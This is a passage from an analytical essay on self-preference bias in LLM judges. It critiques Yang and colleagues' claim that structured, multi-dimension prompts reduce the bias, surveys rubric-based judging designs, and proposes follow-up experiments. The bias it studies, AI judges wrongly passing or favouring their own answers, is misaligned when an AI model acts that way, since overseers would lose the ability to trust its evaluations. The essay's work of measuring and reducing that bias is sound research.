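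| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
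| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of large numbers. The median improvement was about fourfold, measured by dividing the error ratio without splitting by the error ratio with it. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as roughly 20-fold, which overstates it because their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the two ratios. Among the four smaller numbers, splitting significantly improved the estimate for the coin and made the one for Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse. The other two also got worse, but not significantly.

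MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work well. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not all go in the same direction. If someone overestimates each of two parts by 20%, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The immigration question failed the last two conditions. People were as uncertain about each part as they were about the total, and their errors were not independent.

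These conditions also matter for rating quality. The halo effect pushes errors in the same direction, because one general impression raises or lowers every score. Some parts of a quality judgement may also be no easier than the whole. A marker who knows nothing about a subject may find it harder to judge whether an essay is accurate than which of two essays seems better.

Estimating a quantity also differs from judging quality. The number of packs of film is the product of its parts, so accurate answers to the smaller questions guarantee an accurate total, but nobody has an equation that gives the quality of an essay from its accuracy, depth and clarity. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered how reviewers should rate grant proposals, it refused to switch to disaggregated ratings, in which reviewers score each aspect separately, because no one had compared them with overall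 ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two studies designed to make that comparison.

Whether splitting a judgment into parts helps can depend on the outcome researchers measure, as a study of job ratings shows. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013) reproduces the study's abstract. The researchers asked 115 workers to rate their own jobs on 13 scales, on two occasions. Workers agreed with one another more when a formula calculated the overall rating from separate ones than when they gave a single overall rating. But the single overall ratings were just as consistent between occasions, and they matched the ratings of job analysts and supervisors just as well.

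The formula alone could produce that pattern. Suppose two people rate a job 8 for variety and 6 for responsibility. The first cares more about variety and weights the ratings 70 to 30, which gives an overall rating of 7.4. The second uses the opposite weights and gets 6.6. A formula with equal weights gives 7 for both. Their disagreement disappears, although neither has judged the job more accurately.

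Teachers often mark essays analytically, giving a separate mark for each of several criteria they have chosen in advance. Sadler (2009) questions this practice in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, and argued in a keynote talk that its theoretical backing is weak and that it often produces unsound judgements. This is an argument, not an experiment, but it identifies a real risk, since a fixed list can miss whatever makes a particular essay good or bad. Changing the rating scale can also change what a mark means. In a study of English tests for non-native speakers, using a different type of scale for the writing section changed how to interpret that section and could make total scores no longer comparable.

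These findings concern accuracy, agreement and the meaning of scores, not whether judging in parts makes people less inclined to favour their own work.

### Who combines the ratings

Yang and colleagues cite *Clinical versus actuarial judgment*, a 1989 article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, for the claim that structured protocols improve human decisions. The article instead compares clinical judgement, in which an expert combines information in his or her head, with actuarial judgement, in which a statistical rule combines it using relationships found in earlier cases. Given the same information, the rule usually does as well as the expert or better.

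Suppose an admissions office has a grade average, a test score and an essay mark for each applicant. A committee could discuss the three numbers and decide, or the office could put them into a formula. If the formula predicts students' later results better, the office has a good reason to use it. But that wouldn't show that the essay marker would be more accurate or less biased if they gave five separate marks instead of one. If the marker unfairly favours some applicants, the formula will use the unfair marks.

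Meehl's own explanation was that people are bad at weighting. Cremieux's *The Holistic Judgment Conceit* quotes a passage in which Meehl points out that a supermarket clerk adds up the prices rather than guessing the bill by looking at the pile of shopping. Meehl saw no good reason to believe that people can find the best weights by intuition, or that they apply their own weights consistently. This is an argument for using a rule to combine the evidence, and it would apply even to a judge with unlimited working memory if that judge changed the weights from case to case.

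Many studies that split a judgement into parts also change how the parts are combined. In the job study, the workers rated separate parts and a formula produced the total. Armstrong and his co-authors mention earlier research by Hillel Einhorn, who found that decomposition was better than global judgement at predicting how long people with Hodgkin's disease would live. The title of Einhorn's article, *Expert measurement and mechanical combination*, describes both changes. It is therefore hard to know how much of any improvement comes from the separate ratings and how much from the rule for combining them.

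### Three possible benefits

Splitting could therefore help a judge in three ways, and each of them calls for a different test.

Splitting a judgment into separate ratings may work because it lowers cognitive load. If so, it should help most when there are many attributes to weigh or the judge is distracted, and very little when there are only two or three attributes. A 1977 experiment compared holistic and split assessments of job descriptions with three attributes and got very similar results from both. That fits the load explanation, but it would also fit if splitting had no benefit at all. A better test would vary the number of attributes and keep everything else the same, including how the ratings are combined.

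The second is independence. Separate ratings can correct one another only if their errors differ. Suppose five ratings each have a typical error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the mean has a typical error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of the mean is √((1 + 4 × 0.6)/5), or about 0.82 points, so most of the benefit is gone. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias, so a judge who adds half a point to every rating also adds half a point to the mean. To test for independence, researchers could compare one judge who answers all the questions with several judges who each see only one question and the evidence for it.

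The third is a fixed aggregation rule, which has the strongest support in human research. It could limit favouritism for reasons unrelated to cognitive load. A judge free to choose the weights can decide that clarity matters most when a favourite answer is clear, and that depth matters most when it is thorough. A fixed rule prevents this, although the judge can still inflate the separate ratings. The test is to collect one set of separate ratings and combine them twice, once by the judge's own overall verdict and once by the rule.

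Yang and colleagues' method introduces separate questions and a majority vote at the same time, so even if self-preference really fell, we couldn't tell which change caused it.

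## How a judgement is split, scored and recombined

A developer who splits a judgement must choose the questions, the form of the answers, the number of prompts and the rule that combines the results. Yang and colleagues chose five fixed dimensions, forced choices and a majority vote. Other researchers have chosen differently, and each choice affects where a judge's preference for its own answers can bias the result.

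### From G-Eval to yes/no criteria

G-Eval (2023) is an early design for LLM judges. As *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) describes it, the developer writes the evaluation criteria and the model writes steps for applying them. The judge then reads the criteria, the steps and the text, and scores each aspect, such as coherence, from 1 to 5.

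*FLASK* (2023) divides quality into 12 skills and marks which of them each task requires. It reports that this finer scoring made model judges less sensitive to changes in style. If style causes self-preference, finer scoring might reduce that too, but this result does not come from a test of judges on their own answers.

Later that year, *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) let the model choose the criteria. The model reads the user's question, without the answers, and lists what a good answer needs. It then scores both answers, using a separate prompt for each criterion. Finally, either a program adds up the scores or the model reads its own evaluations and gives a verdict. *LLM-Rubric*, which first appeared in 2024, replaced this last step with a small neural network trained on human ratings.

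In 2025 and 2026, many researchers moved to criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. In their survey, Chen, Han and colleagues call rubrics made of such criteria "atomic" and rubrics that score broad dimensions "analytic". One atomic example is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Another is Prosa, a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots, for which a model wrote the criteria.

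### Who chooses the questions

Experts can put the correct answer into the criterion. For *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) told their experts to write "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" rather than just "Calculates the length of side AB". This could help when a judge would make the same mistake as the answer it is grading, because it can check for "12 meters" without knowing how to solve the problem. The drawback is the work involved, as each GIM problem took about 11 hours of people's time, including drafting and review.

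A model can write criteria for any number of tasks, but its own preferences may become the standard. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the criteria for each conversation after it had seen three sample answers, one by GPT-5.2 itself and another by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models were among the 16 that the benchmark ranked. If GPT-5.2 tends to include a certain detail and writes a criterion that rewards it, GPT-5.2 gains an advantage even when the judge is impartial. Saha and colleagues' model writes its criteria before it sees any answers, which removes part of this risk, although they may still favour the kind of answer it would have written.

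Choosing between fixed dimensions and criteria written for each task involves a similar trade-off. With a fixed list, nobody can tailor the questions to a favourite answer, and scores on different tasks refer to the same qualities, but the list may suit some tasks badly. When Saha and colleagues' model generated its own criteria, the most common were clarity, relevance and creativity for writing, and efficiency, completeness and accuracy for code. Chen, Han and colleagues cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible standard of quality. This is close to Sadler's objection to preset criteria in essay marking.

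Broad dimensions also give the judge more room for interpretation. "Depth" could mean more detail, more background or a better explanation, and a judge can use whichever meaning favours its own answer. A specific criterion such as "states a soaking time" gives it much less room to do this.

### Numbers, forced choices and checks

A graded score records the size of a difference and allows ties, but judges use the scale differently. The five judges in GIM differed in average leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues estimate one constant for each judge and subtract it from that judge's scores. This corrects for a judge's general leniency, but not for any extra leniency toward its own answers.

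A forced choice needs no scale, but the judge has to pick a winner even on dimensions where the answers hardly differ.

A yes/no check limits the judge to two verdicts, so it can't give partial credit. GIM keeps some partial credit by letting the judge score each criterion between 0 and 1.

### One prompt or several

The judge can answer all the questions in one prompt or each in its own. Prosa's judges mark all the criteria for an answer, about 13 on average, in a single prompt. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate prompt for each question so that the judge's response to one can't influence its response to the next.

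Separate prompts keep the judge from seeing its earlier verdicts, but it still sees the whole answer each time, including the formatting and phrasing, so a stylistic cue can affect every verdict. To judge accuracy without that cue, it would need to see only the factual claims.

Saha and colleagues compared the two arrangements on MT-Bench's writing questions. In both, Llama 2 70B first wrote its own criteria. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers in 43% of cases when it applied all the criteria in one prompt, and in 17% when it applied each in a separate prompt. Separate prompts also led to higher agreement with human raters. A stronger judge may gain less, since GPT-4's verdict changed in about 17% of cases whether it used the full method or simply chose the better answer.

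They also looked at GPT-4's judgements of pairs that included a GPT-4 answer. Splitting the judgement raised its agreement with humans from 51% to 54%. The researchers present this as a reduction in self-preference, but acknowledge that higher agreement doesn't necessarily show that. The judge could have made fewer mistakes of other kinds and still favoured its own answers as much as before.

It is unclear which arrangement Yang and colleagues used. In the text, they describe five explicit choices followed by a majority vote. Under the prompt in their appendix, the judge receives all five questions at once, then must decide "based on overall quality" and output a single letter. A judge that followed this prompt would give no separate verdicts to count.

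### Rules for combining the verdicts

The simplest rule gives every verdict the same weight. In Prosa, a model's score is the percentage of all criteria that it meets:

score = 100 × (criteria met) ÷ (all criteria).

The rule pools criteria across conversations, so a conversation with 20 criteria counts twice as much as one with 10.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested whether this made rankings depend less on the judge. When three judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most put seven of the 16 models in the same place. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while GPT-4.1 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 ranked GPT-5.2 first. With yes/no criteria, the same comparison showed 14 models in the same place, and all 16 matched after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria as uninformative or unreliable.

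We would expect this if narrow questions limited favouritism, but it could also be because all three judges used the same criteria. Any advantage those criteria gave GPT-5.2 would appear in all three rankings. One filter could even preserve such an advantage, because it removed criteria that the two top-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed.

The researchers also report that filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, which they describe as better discrimination. Most of that increase is probably an arithmetic effect of having fewer criteria. Filtering removed 34.9% of the criteria, and if those did nothing to separate the models, removing them would by itself divide every gap by 0.651, making it 54% wider.

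GIM weights each score by the judge's confidence. For each of *n* criteria, the judge gives a score *s* and a confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1, and the result is the average of *s* × *c* over the *n* criteria. An answer with full scores on every criterion therefore gets 0.9 if the judge's confidence is 0.9 throughout, but only 0.6 if it is 0.6. This could create a new source of self-preference, because a judge that is more confident about text in a familiar style would give its own answers higher results even if it gave every answer the same scores.

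### Learned weights in LLM-Rubric

Hashemi and colleagues learn the combination from human ratings. Their judge, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about a conversation between a user and a technical-support chatbot. Eight cover matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The researchers record the probability that GPT-3.5 gives to every possible answer, which preserves its uncertainty. A calibration network then uses all these probabilities, **x**, to predict how a particular human rater *a* would answer question *i*:

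**z**₁ = σ((*W*₁ + *W*₁ᵃ)[1; **x**])

**z**₂ = σ((*W*₂ + *W*₂ᵃ)[1; **z**₁])

predicted probabilities = softmax((*V*ᵢ + *V*ᵢᵃ)[1; **z**₂])

Each line multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. The weights *W* and *V* are the same for all raters, while those marked *a* adjust for each rater's tastes and use of the scale. The extra 1 lets the network add a constant, σ is a nonlinear function, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The final score is the mean of the predicted distribution. If the network predicts a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the score is 3.4.

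The researchers trained the network on one part of a set of 741 human evaluations of artificial conversations and tested it on another. The table shows how well three methods predicted user satisfaction. The error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Error | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction rating | 0.856 | 0.182 |
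| Network using only that rating | 0.801 | 0.198 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.401 |

Guessing the average rating every time gave an error of 0.82, which was lower than the error of GPT-3.5's direct rating. Calibrating that rating alone barely helped, so the gain seems to come from the other eight questions.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though. The correlation doubled but is still modest, at 0.401. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.82, a prediction with that correlation must have an error of at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²), or about 0.75. The reported error of 0.396 is possible only if the error and the correlation come from different groupings of the ratings.

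Learned weights could in principle reduce self-preference, because a network could learn to give less weight to a dimension on which the judge overrates its own answers. Hashemi and colleagues couldn't test this because GPT-3.5 both generated the chatbot's side of every conversation and judged it, so they had no answers from other models to compare.

### One pair of answers, two designs

The showerhead answers show how much the design can matter. The verdicts here are invented, but the answers' features are real. Suppose a judge slightly prefers Kimi's style.

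In the first design, the judge makes five forced choices. It picks Claude's answer for accuracy because of the warning about the finish, and Kimi's for depth because it states how much vinegar to use and suggests brushing. The answers hardly differ in relevance, logic or clarity, but the judge still has to choose. If style tips all three choices towards Kimi's answer, Kimi wins by four votes to one, which looks decisive even though three of its four votes reflect only style.

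In the second design, the judge checks six criteria: whether the answer recommends a common household cleaner, says to secure the bag, gives a soaking time, says to rinse afterwards, states the amount of vinegar, and warns about the finish. Both answers meet the first four. Only Kimi's states the amount of vinegar and only Claude's warns about the finish, so each scores five out of six.

The judge's taste in style had little chance to affect this result, but the choice of criteria determined it. Kimi would win five to four without the criterion about the finish, and Claude would win by the same margin without the one about the amount. Yes/no criteria can therefore move the opportunity for bias from the judge to whoever writes the list.

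### What a majority vote does to bias

Suppose two answers are equally good, so an unbiased judge would pick its own half the time. If each of five forced choices independently favours the judge's own answer with probability *p*, the probability that at least three do is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778, or about 0.683. The vote is more biased than any single choice because the bias pushes all five choices the same way.

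The result is different when the bias affects only some dimensions. If one dimension always favours the judge's own answer and the other four choices are fair, the biased dimension decides the vote only when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. It therefore raises that answer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/16 = 0.6875. With two such dimensions, the judge's answer wins with at least one of the three remaining votes, so its chance is 7/8.

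| Bias in the five choices | Chance that the judge's own answer wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| One favours it with probability 0.6, four are fair | 0.538 |
| All five favour it with probability 0.6 | 0.683 |
| One always favours it, four are fair | 0.688 |
| Two always favour it, three are fair | 0.875 |
| Three or more always favour it | 1.000 |

Whether splitting helps depends on the holistic verdict it replaces. If one stylistic cue always decides that verdict in favour of the judge's own answer, confining the cue to one dimension lowers that answer's chance of winning from 100% to 68.8%. But if the holistic verdict favours the judge's own answer only 60% of the time, replacing it with five choices that each have the same bias raises the figure to 68%.

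Yang and colleagues' measure would show the increase too. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, PIR is the square of the chance of winning and Null-PIR is 0.25. The self-preference score would then rise from 0.6² − 0.25 = 0.11 to 0.683² − 0.25 = 0.22.

Real verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five always agreed, the vote would match each of them and the figure would stay at 0.6, with no amplification but also no benefit from splitting.

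### Averaging graded scores instead

Averaging reduces a bias that affects only one dimension, but not one that all the dimensions share. If a judge adds half a point to its own answer on only one of the five dimensions, the average rises by 0.1.

In a close comparison, though, averaging can amplify a shared bias just as voting does. Suppose the gaps between two answers' scores on five dimensions are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge adds 0.25 points to its own answer on every dimension, that answer wins any one dimension about 60% of the time. Averaging the five gaps reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45 points but leaves the bias at 0.25 points, so the judge's answer has the higher average about 71% of the time, compared with 68% under a majority vote.

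Averaging and majority voting differ most when one dimension has a large bias. If the judge adds 3 points to one answer's clarity score and nothing elsewhere, that answer's average rises by 0.6 points and it wins about 91% of the time. Under a majority vote, it wins about 69% of the time, because clarity is only one vote in five. This limit is a drawback when the difference between answers is real, because an answer with a dangerous factual error can lose on accuracy and still win the vote four to one.

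Saha and colleagues similarly argue that splitting reduced length bias in their tests because length counts only once if it is one of the criteria. This works if length affects only that criterion. But a longer answer may also look deeper and more complete, and a familiar style could seem both clearer and more logical.

Asking separate questions does not guarantee a less biased verdict. Suppose a holistic verdict favours the judge's own answer 60% of the time. A vote over five independent choices improves on that only if each choice favours the judge's own answer less than about 55% of the time, or if the bias is confined to one or two dimensions and is weak enough there not to decide the vote too often.

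## The experiment that reports a 31.5% reduction

The reported 31.5% fall in self-preference comes from a test of four judges. Yang and colleagues took the four of their 20 models with the highest self-preference scores: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each model judged its equal-quality pairs again with only the prompt changed. The pairs contained the same answers to the same 100 AlpacaEval requests, and each model again saw every pair in both orders.

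With the original prompt, the judge had to choose the higher-quality answer and reply with one letter. The researchers compared this prompt with two alternatives. In the chain-of-thought version, the judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the structured version, it had to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before deciding. The table gives each judge's self-preference score, where zero means no measured preference.

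| Judge | Original prompt | Chain of thought | Structured prompt | Change, original to structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 | −70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 | −9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 | −27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 | −21% |

All four scores were lower with the structured prompt, which is the main evidence for the remedy. But the changes vary so much that the average describes none of the judges well. Without LongCat, the average fall is 19%.

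Yang and colleagues write that the average score fell by 31.5%, but this is the mean of the four percentage changes. The mean score fell by 36%, from 0.217 to 0.138. This figure is larger because LongCat started with the highest score and so has more influence on it. The researchers also say that judges with more bias at the start showed larger absolute reductions. This is true of LongCat, but DeepSeek-V3.2 started with the second-highest score and had the smallest reduction.

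All four judges also stayed above 0.08, the paper's cutoff for substantial bias, though LongCat came close. A developer who can choose the judge could get less bias by switching models. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 0.035, and each picked the better answer in more than 80% of clear-cut pairs.

### How firm the four results are

The researchers call the reduction statistically significant for every judge. This is easy to believe for LongCat, whose score fell by 0.215, about ten times the typical standard error of a score (0.022). DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by only 0.020, less than one standard error. Both of its scores come from the same pairs, so some of the chance error cancels out in the difference, but the errors in the two scores would need a correlation of about 0.89 for the fall to be significant at the 5% level. A confidence interval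 for DeepSeek-V3.2's change would show whether it excludes zero.

The researchers also kept the original prompt and varied the threshold for equal quality from 0 to 0.75 points, and LongCat's score ranged from 0.336 down to 0.266. That spread of 0.07 is larger than the effect of the structured prompt on any of the other three judges.

Chain of thought lowered three of the four scores and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 0.008, which is too little to mean much. The average reduction with chain of thought was about 15%, roughly half the structured prompt's. For Gemma 3 27B, the two methods practically tied. Some of the benefit therefore seems achievable without the five dimensions, and only LongCat did much better with them than with chain of thought.

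### Which judges the test left out

Yang and colleagues say the remedy is for judges whose scores are more than 0.08 from zero in either direction. Fourteen of the 20 models met that condition. Eight of them favoured their own answers and six favoured other models' answers, but the test covered only the four with the highest scores. The abstract mentions 20 models and then an average reduction of 31.5%, so a reader could easily miss that the remedy was tested on only four.

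The six judges that underrated themselves would have made a useful test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored −0.229 with the original prompt. If the structured prompt makes judges fairer, Claude's score should rise towards zero, but if it only makes judges harsher on their own answers, the score should fall further. The four judges in the experiment had positive scores, which either effect would lower, so the results can't show which one occurred.

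Two of the judges that the researchers included are questionable. One, Gemma 3 12B, picked the better answer in 78% of clear-cut pairs, which is below their 80% requirement. They describe the self-preference scores of judges that fail this requirement as practically meaningless. But Gemma missed it by only two percentage points, and leaving Gemma out changes the average reduction only slightly, from 31.5% to 33%.

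The other problem affects both Gemma models. The researchers say they excluded the benchmark judges' model families to avoid family bias, but Google makes both Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two benchmark judges. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the Gemma answer in an "equal" pair will tend to be slightly worse than the other answer. Gemma would then seem to favour itself less than it really does. This wouldn't by itself explain a change between prompts, but it makes the scores for both prompts less certain.

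### Five choices or one letter

Yang and colleagues describe five choices and a majority vote, but the prompt in their appendix allows only a single overall letter as output, so there is no way to count five votes from it.

The difference matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In chain of thought, the judge can therefore use its written reasoning when it reaches a verdict. With the printed structured prompt, a judge that answers directly can't write down its verdict on accuracy before it considers depth. It reads a longer instruction and then produces one letter, as before. A judge that writes hidden reasoning first could work through the questions there, but the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

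If the researchers ran this prompt, the judge still gave a holistic verdict after a reminder of five things to consider, and the fixed voting rule played no part. That is not decomposition in the usual sense, so the 31.5% would be evidence about the wording of a holistic prompt. They may instead have run a version that returned five letters and printed the wrong prompt in the paper. They state that their code and data are public, so the files may show which prompt they used.

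The two procedures could easily give different verdicts. One of the 100 requests is "Write 'Test'", and two good answers might both be that single word. A judge that had to return five choices, including which answer had more depth and which had better logic, would make all five arbitrarily, while a judge using the printed prompt would make one arbitrary choice.

The description of the baseline doesn't match the results either. In their methods, Yang and colleagues say that the baseline judge scores each answer separately on the five dimensions, from 0 to 10, and averages the scores. They argue that one stylistic cue can raise all five scores, since the judge doesn't have to compare the two answers directly. But the baseline results for all four models match their scores with the pairwise, one-letter prompt to three decimal places. A different method would be very unlikely to produce the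 same four numbers, so the pairwise prompt was almost certainly the real baseline.

The baseline in the written description already splits the judgement into five dimensions, so an improvement on it would show an advantage of forced choices over numerical scores, but would not show whether splitting helps. With the pairwise baseline, the experiment at least compares a plain holistic prompt with one that mentions dimensions. But the pairwise baseline also weakens the researchers' explanation of the result, because they expected the remedy to work partly by making the judge compare the answers directly, and the judge was already doing that.

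### The appeal to objectivity

The structured prompt differs from the original in more than the five questions. It opens with a call for an "objective and thorough evaluation", followed by a statement that the structured approach reduces cognitive bias and makes the comparison more objective. This wording alone might lead a judge to favour itself less.

The original prompt also appeals to fairness by addressing the judge as "an impartial evaluator". The structured prompt calls the judge an expert instead, but makes a longer and more explicit appeal to fairness elsewhere. Since the appeal isn't new, it is unlikely to explain all of LongCat's 70% fall. It could more plausibly explain the smaller changes in the other three scores.

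### The same dimensions on both sides

The structured prompt directs the judge to the same five dimensions that the benchmark judges scored when the researchers matched the answers. This overlap could lower the self-preference score even if splitting a judgement has no special effect on bias.

Suppose LongCat rates warm, chatty answers higher and tends to write that way itself. With the original prompt, it can count tone as part of quality. The benchmark judges had no dimension for tone, so two answers can count as equal even when LongCat's is much warmer, and LongCat then picks its own. Once the prompt names five dimensions that don't include tone, LongCat may give tone less weight, and its own answers would lose their advantage.

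That would be an improvement for a developer who wants the judge to apply those five dimensions. But it would come from telling the judge what to value, and a single sentence in a holistic prompt might do the same. It would also depend on which dimensions were chosen. If the list had included "engaging tone", LongCat's preference for its own answers might have grown.

A majority vote across the dimensions could also favor one answer in a pair that counts as equal, because the researchers matched the answers only on their average scores. Suppose the benchmark judges give answer A 0.25 points more than answer B for relevance, accuracy and depth, 0.25 less for logic and 0.5 less for clarity. The differences add up to zero, so the pair counts as equal. But A wins the vote by three to two if the judge agrees with the benchmark scores.

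A model whose average depends on one or two outstanding dimensions would therefore lose many of these votes fairly. Its self-preference score would fall when the researchers switched to majority voting, even if its bias had not decreased. The score of a model with the opposite profile would rise. Null-PIR does not correct for either effect.

### A possible change in order consistency

The self-preference score is roughly *c* × (*s* − ½), where *c* is how consistent the judge's verdicts are and *s* is the share of consistent verdicts that favour its own answer. A new prompt could lower the score by reducing either one, but only a lower *s* would mean that the judge favours itself less.

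With the original prompt, LongCat's *c* was about 0.868 and its *s* about 0.854. If *c* fell to 0.6 and *s* stayed the same, the score would fall by 31% to about 0.212 (0.6 × 0.354), with no change in the direction of its consistent verdicts. LongCat's chain-of-thought score was almost exactly the same, at 0.211, although this could be a coincidence.

The next table applies the same calculation to the structured prompt. The last two columns show how far *c* alone would have to fall to explain each result, and how far *s* would have to fall if *c* did not change.

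| Judge | Original *c* | Original *s* | *c* needed if only *c* changed | *s* needed if only *s* changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 85% | 26% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 83% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 72% | 62% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 68% | 66% | 64% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models, a moderate loss of consistency would be enough to explain the reduction. A longer prompt that draws attention to five qualities on which the answers hardly differ could plausibly cause such a loss. LongCat would have to become inconsistent in about three quarters of pairs, which seems much less likely, so its self-preference probably did weaken.

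This assumes the researchers remeasured Null-PIR with the structured prompt, as their definition of the score implies. If they instead subtracted the old Null-PIR of 0.434, a fall in LongCat's consistency to about 62% would also explain its result.

Consistency could also have risen. When Saha and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a separate prompt for each criterion, the order of the answers changed its verdicts much less often. If something similar happened here, the fall in the score would understate the fall in the judges' self-preference. We can't tell from the scores in the mitigation test whether consistency rose or fell, but we could tell from PIR and Null-PIR for the structured prompt.

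### The claim that accuracy held up

A lower score is useful only if the judge can still recognise a better answer. Yang and colleagues report that the four judges picked the better answer in clear-cut pairs about as well as before, but they give no figures for the structured prompt.

Figures from the same check with the structured prompt would provide limited reassurance. With the original prompt, LongCat picked the better answer in 87 of 100 pairs. If it had picked 80 with the structured prompt, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors for two independent samples. A judge could also do well on clear-cut pairs and still become worse at telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

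### Stated limits and later work

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the two benchmark judges, that 100 requests are too few for firm conclusions about some types of task, and that the requests are mostly in English. They also could not fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for its family's. This last limit affects the mitigation test because each Gemma model's answers could be compared with the other's, and DeepSeek-V3.2's with those of two other DeepSeek models. If a judge favors answers from related models as much as its own, these comparisons will make its self-preference look weaker.

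A brief search in October 2026 found no replication of the mitigation test and no published reply to it. Awuni and colleagues appear to cite the study among earlier work on self-preference, but no judge in their experiment was given its own answers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reduction.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Researchers could tell most of these explanations apart by running a series of prompts, each changing one thing, on the same judges and pairs.

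| Version | What the judge does | What this version adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives one letter for the better answer | The original prompt |
| 2 | Does the same, after a reworded request | New wording only |
| 3 | Does the same, after an appeal to be objective | The appeal |
| 4 | Does the same, after reading the names of the five dimensions | The shared standard of quality |
| 5 | Gives a letter for each dimension, then an overall letter | Separate verdicts |
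| 6 | Nothing new: a program counts the five letters from version 5 | The voting rule |

If the cognitive-load argument is right, self-preference should fall clearly between versions 4 and 5, when the judge first has to give separate verdicts. If most of the fall comes earlier, it is due to the wording or the choice of dimensions, and if most of it comes between versions 5 and 6, it is due to the voting rule.

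Version 2 is needed because the researchers chose the four judges for having the highest scores with one particular prompt. Extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again under slightly different conditions. A harmless rewording would show how much the scores fall for that reason alone.

Researchers could test whether the shared dimensions matter by repeating version 5 with qualities that were not used to match the pairs, such as originality and tone. For every version, they should publish PIR and Null-PIR along with the score, and include the judges that underrate themselves.

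One more comparison would test whether splitting works by limiting the influence of style. Researchers could run versions 1 and 6 on the original answers, and again on answers disguised with a few synonyms, a technique Mahbub and Feng used. If splitting mainly keeps a familiar style from affecting the whole verdict, it should help less with the disguised answers, which have less of that style. If it helps just as much, it probably works in some other way.

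## Self-preference when the criteria can be checked

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still favour themselves when they only have to mark specific criteria as met or not met. Unlike Yang and colleagues, who relied on two LLMs to assess quality, they mostly used tasks that a program can check. They released the study in April 2026 and later revised it for the COLM conference.

Twelve models wrote answers and judged their own and one another's. They were three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

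The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The study used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a test that the code must pass. No program can check the medical advice in HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five of the judges, one from each family, as the reference.

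### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the HSPP ratio, which compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table covers one judge from each family, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
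| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
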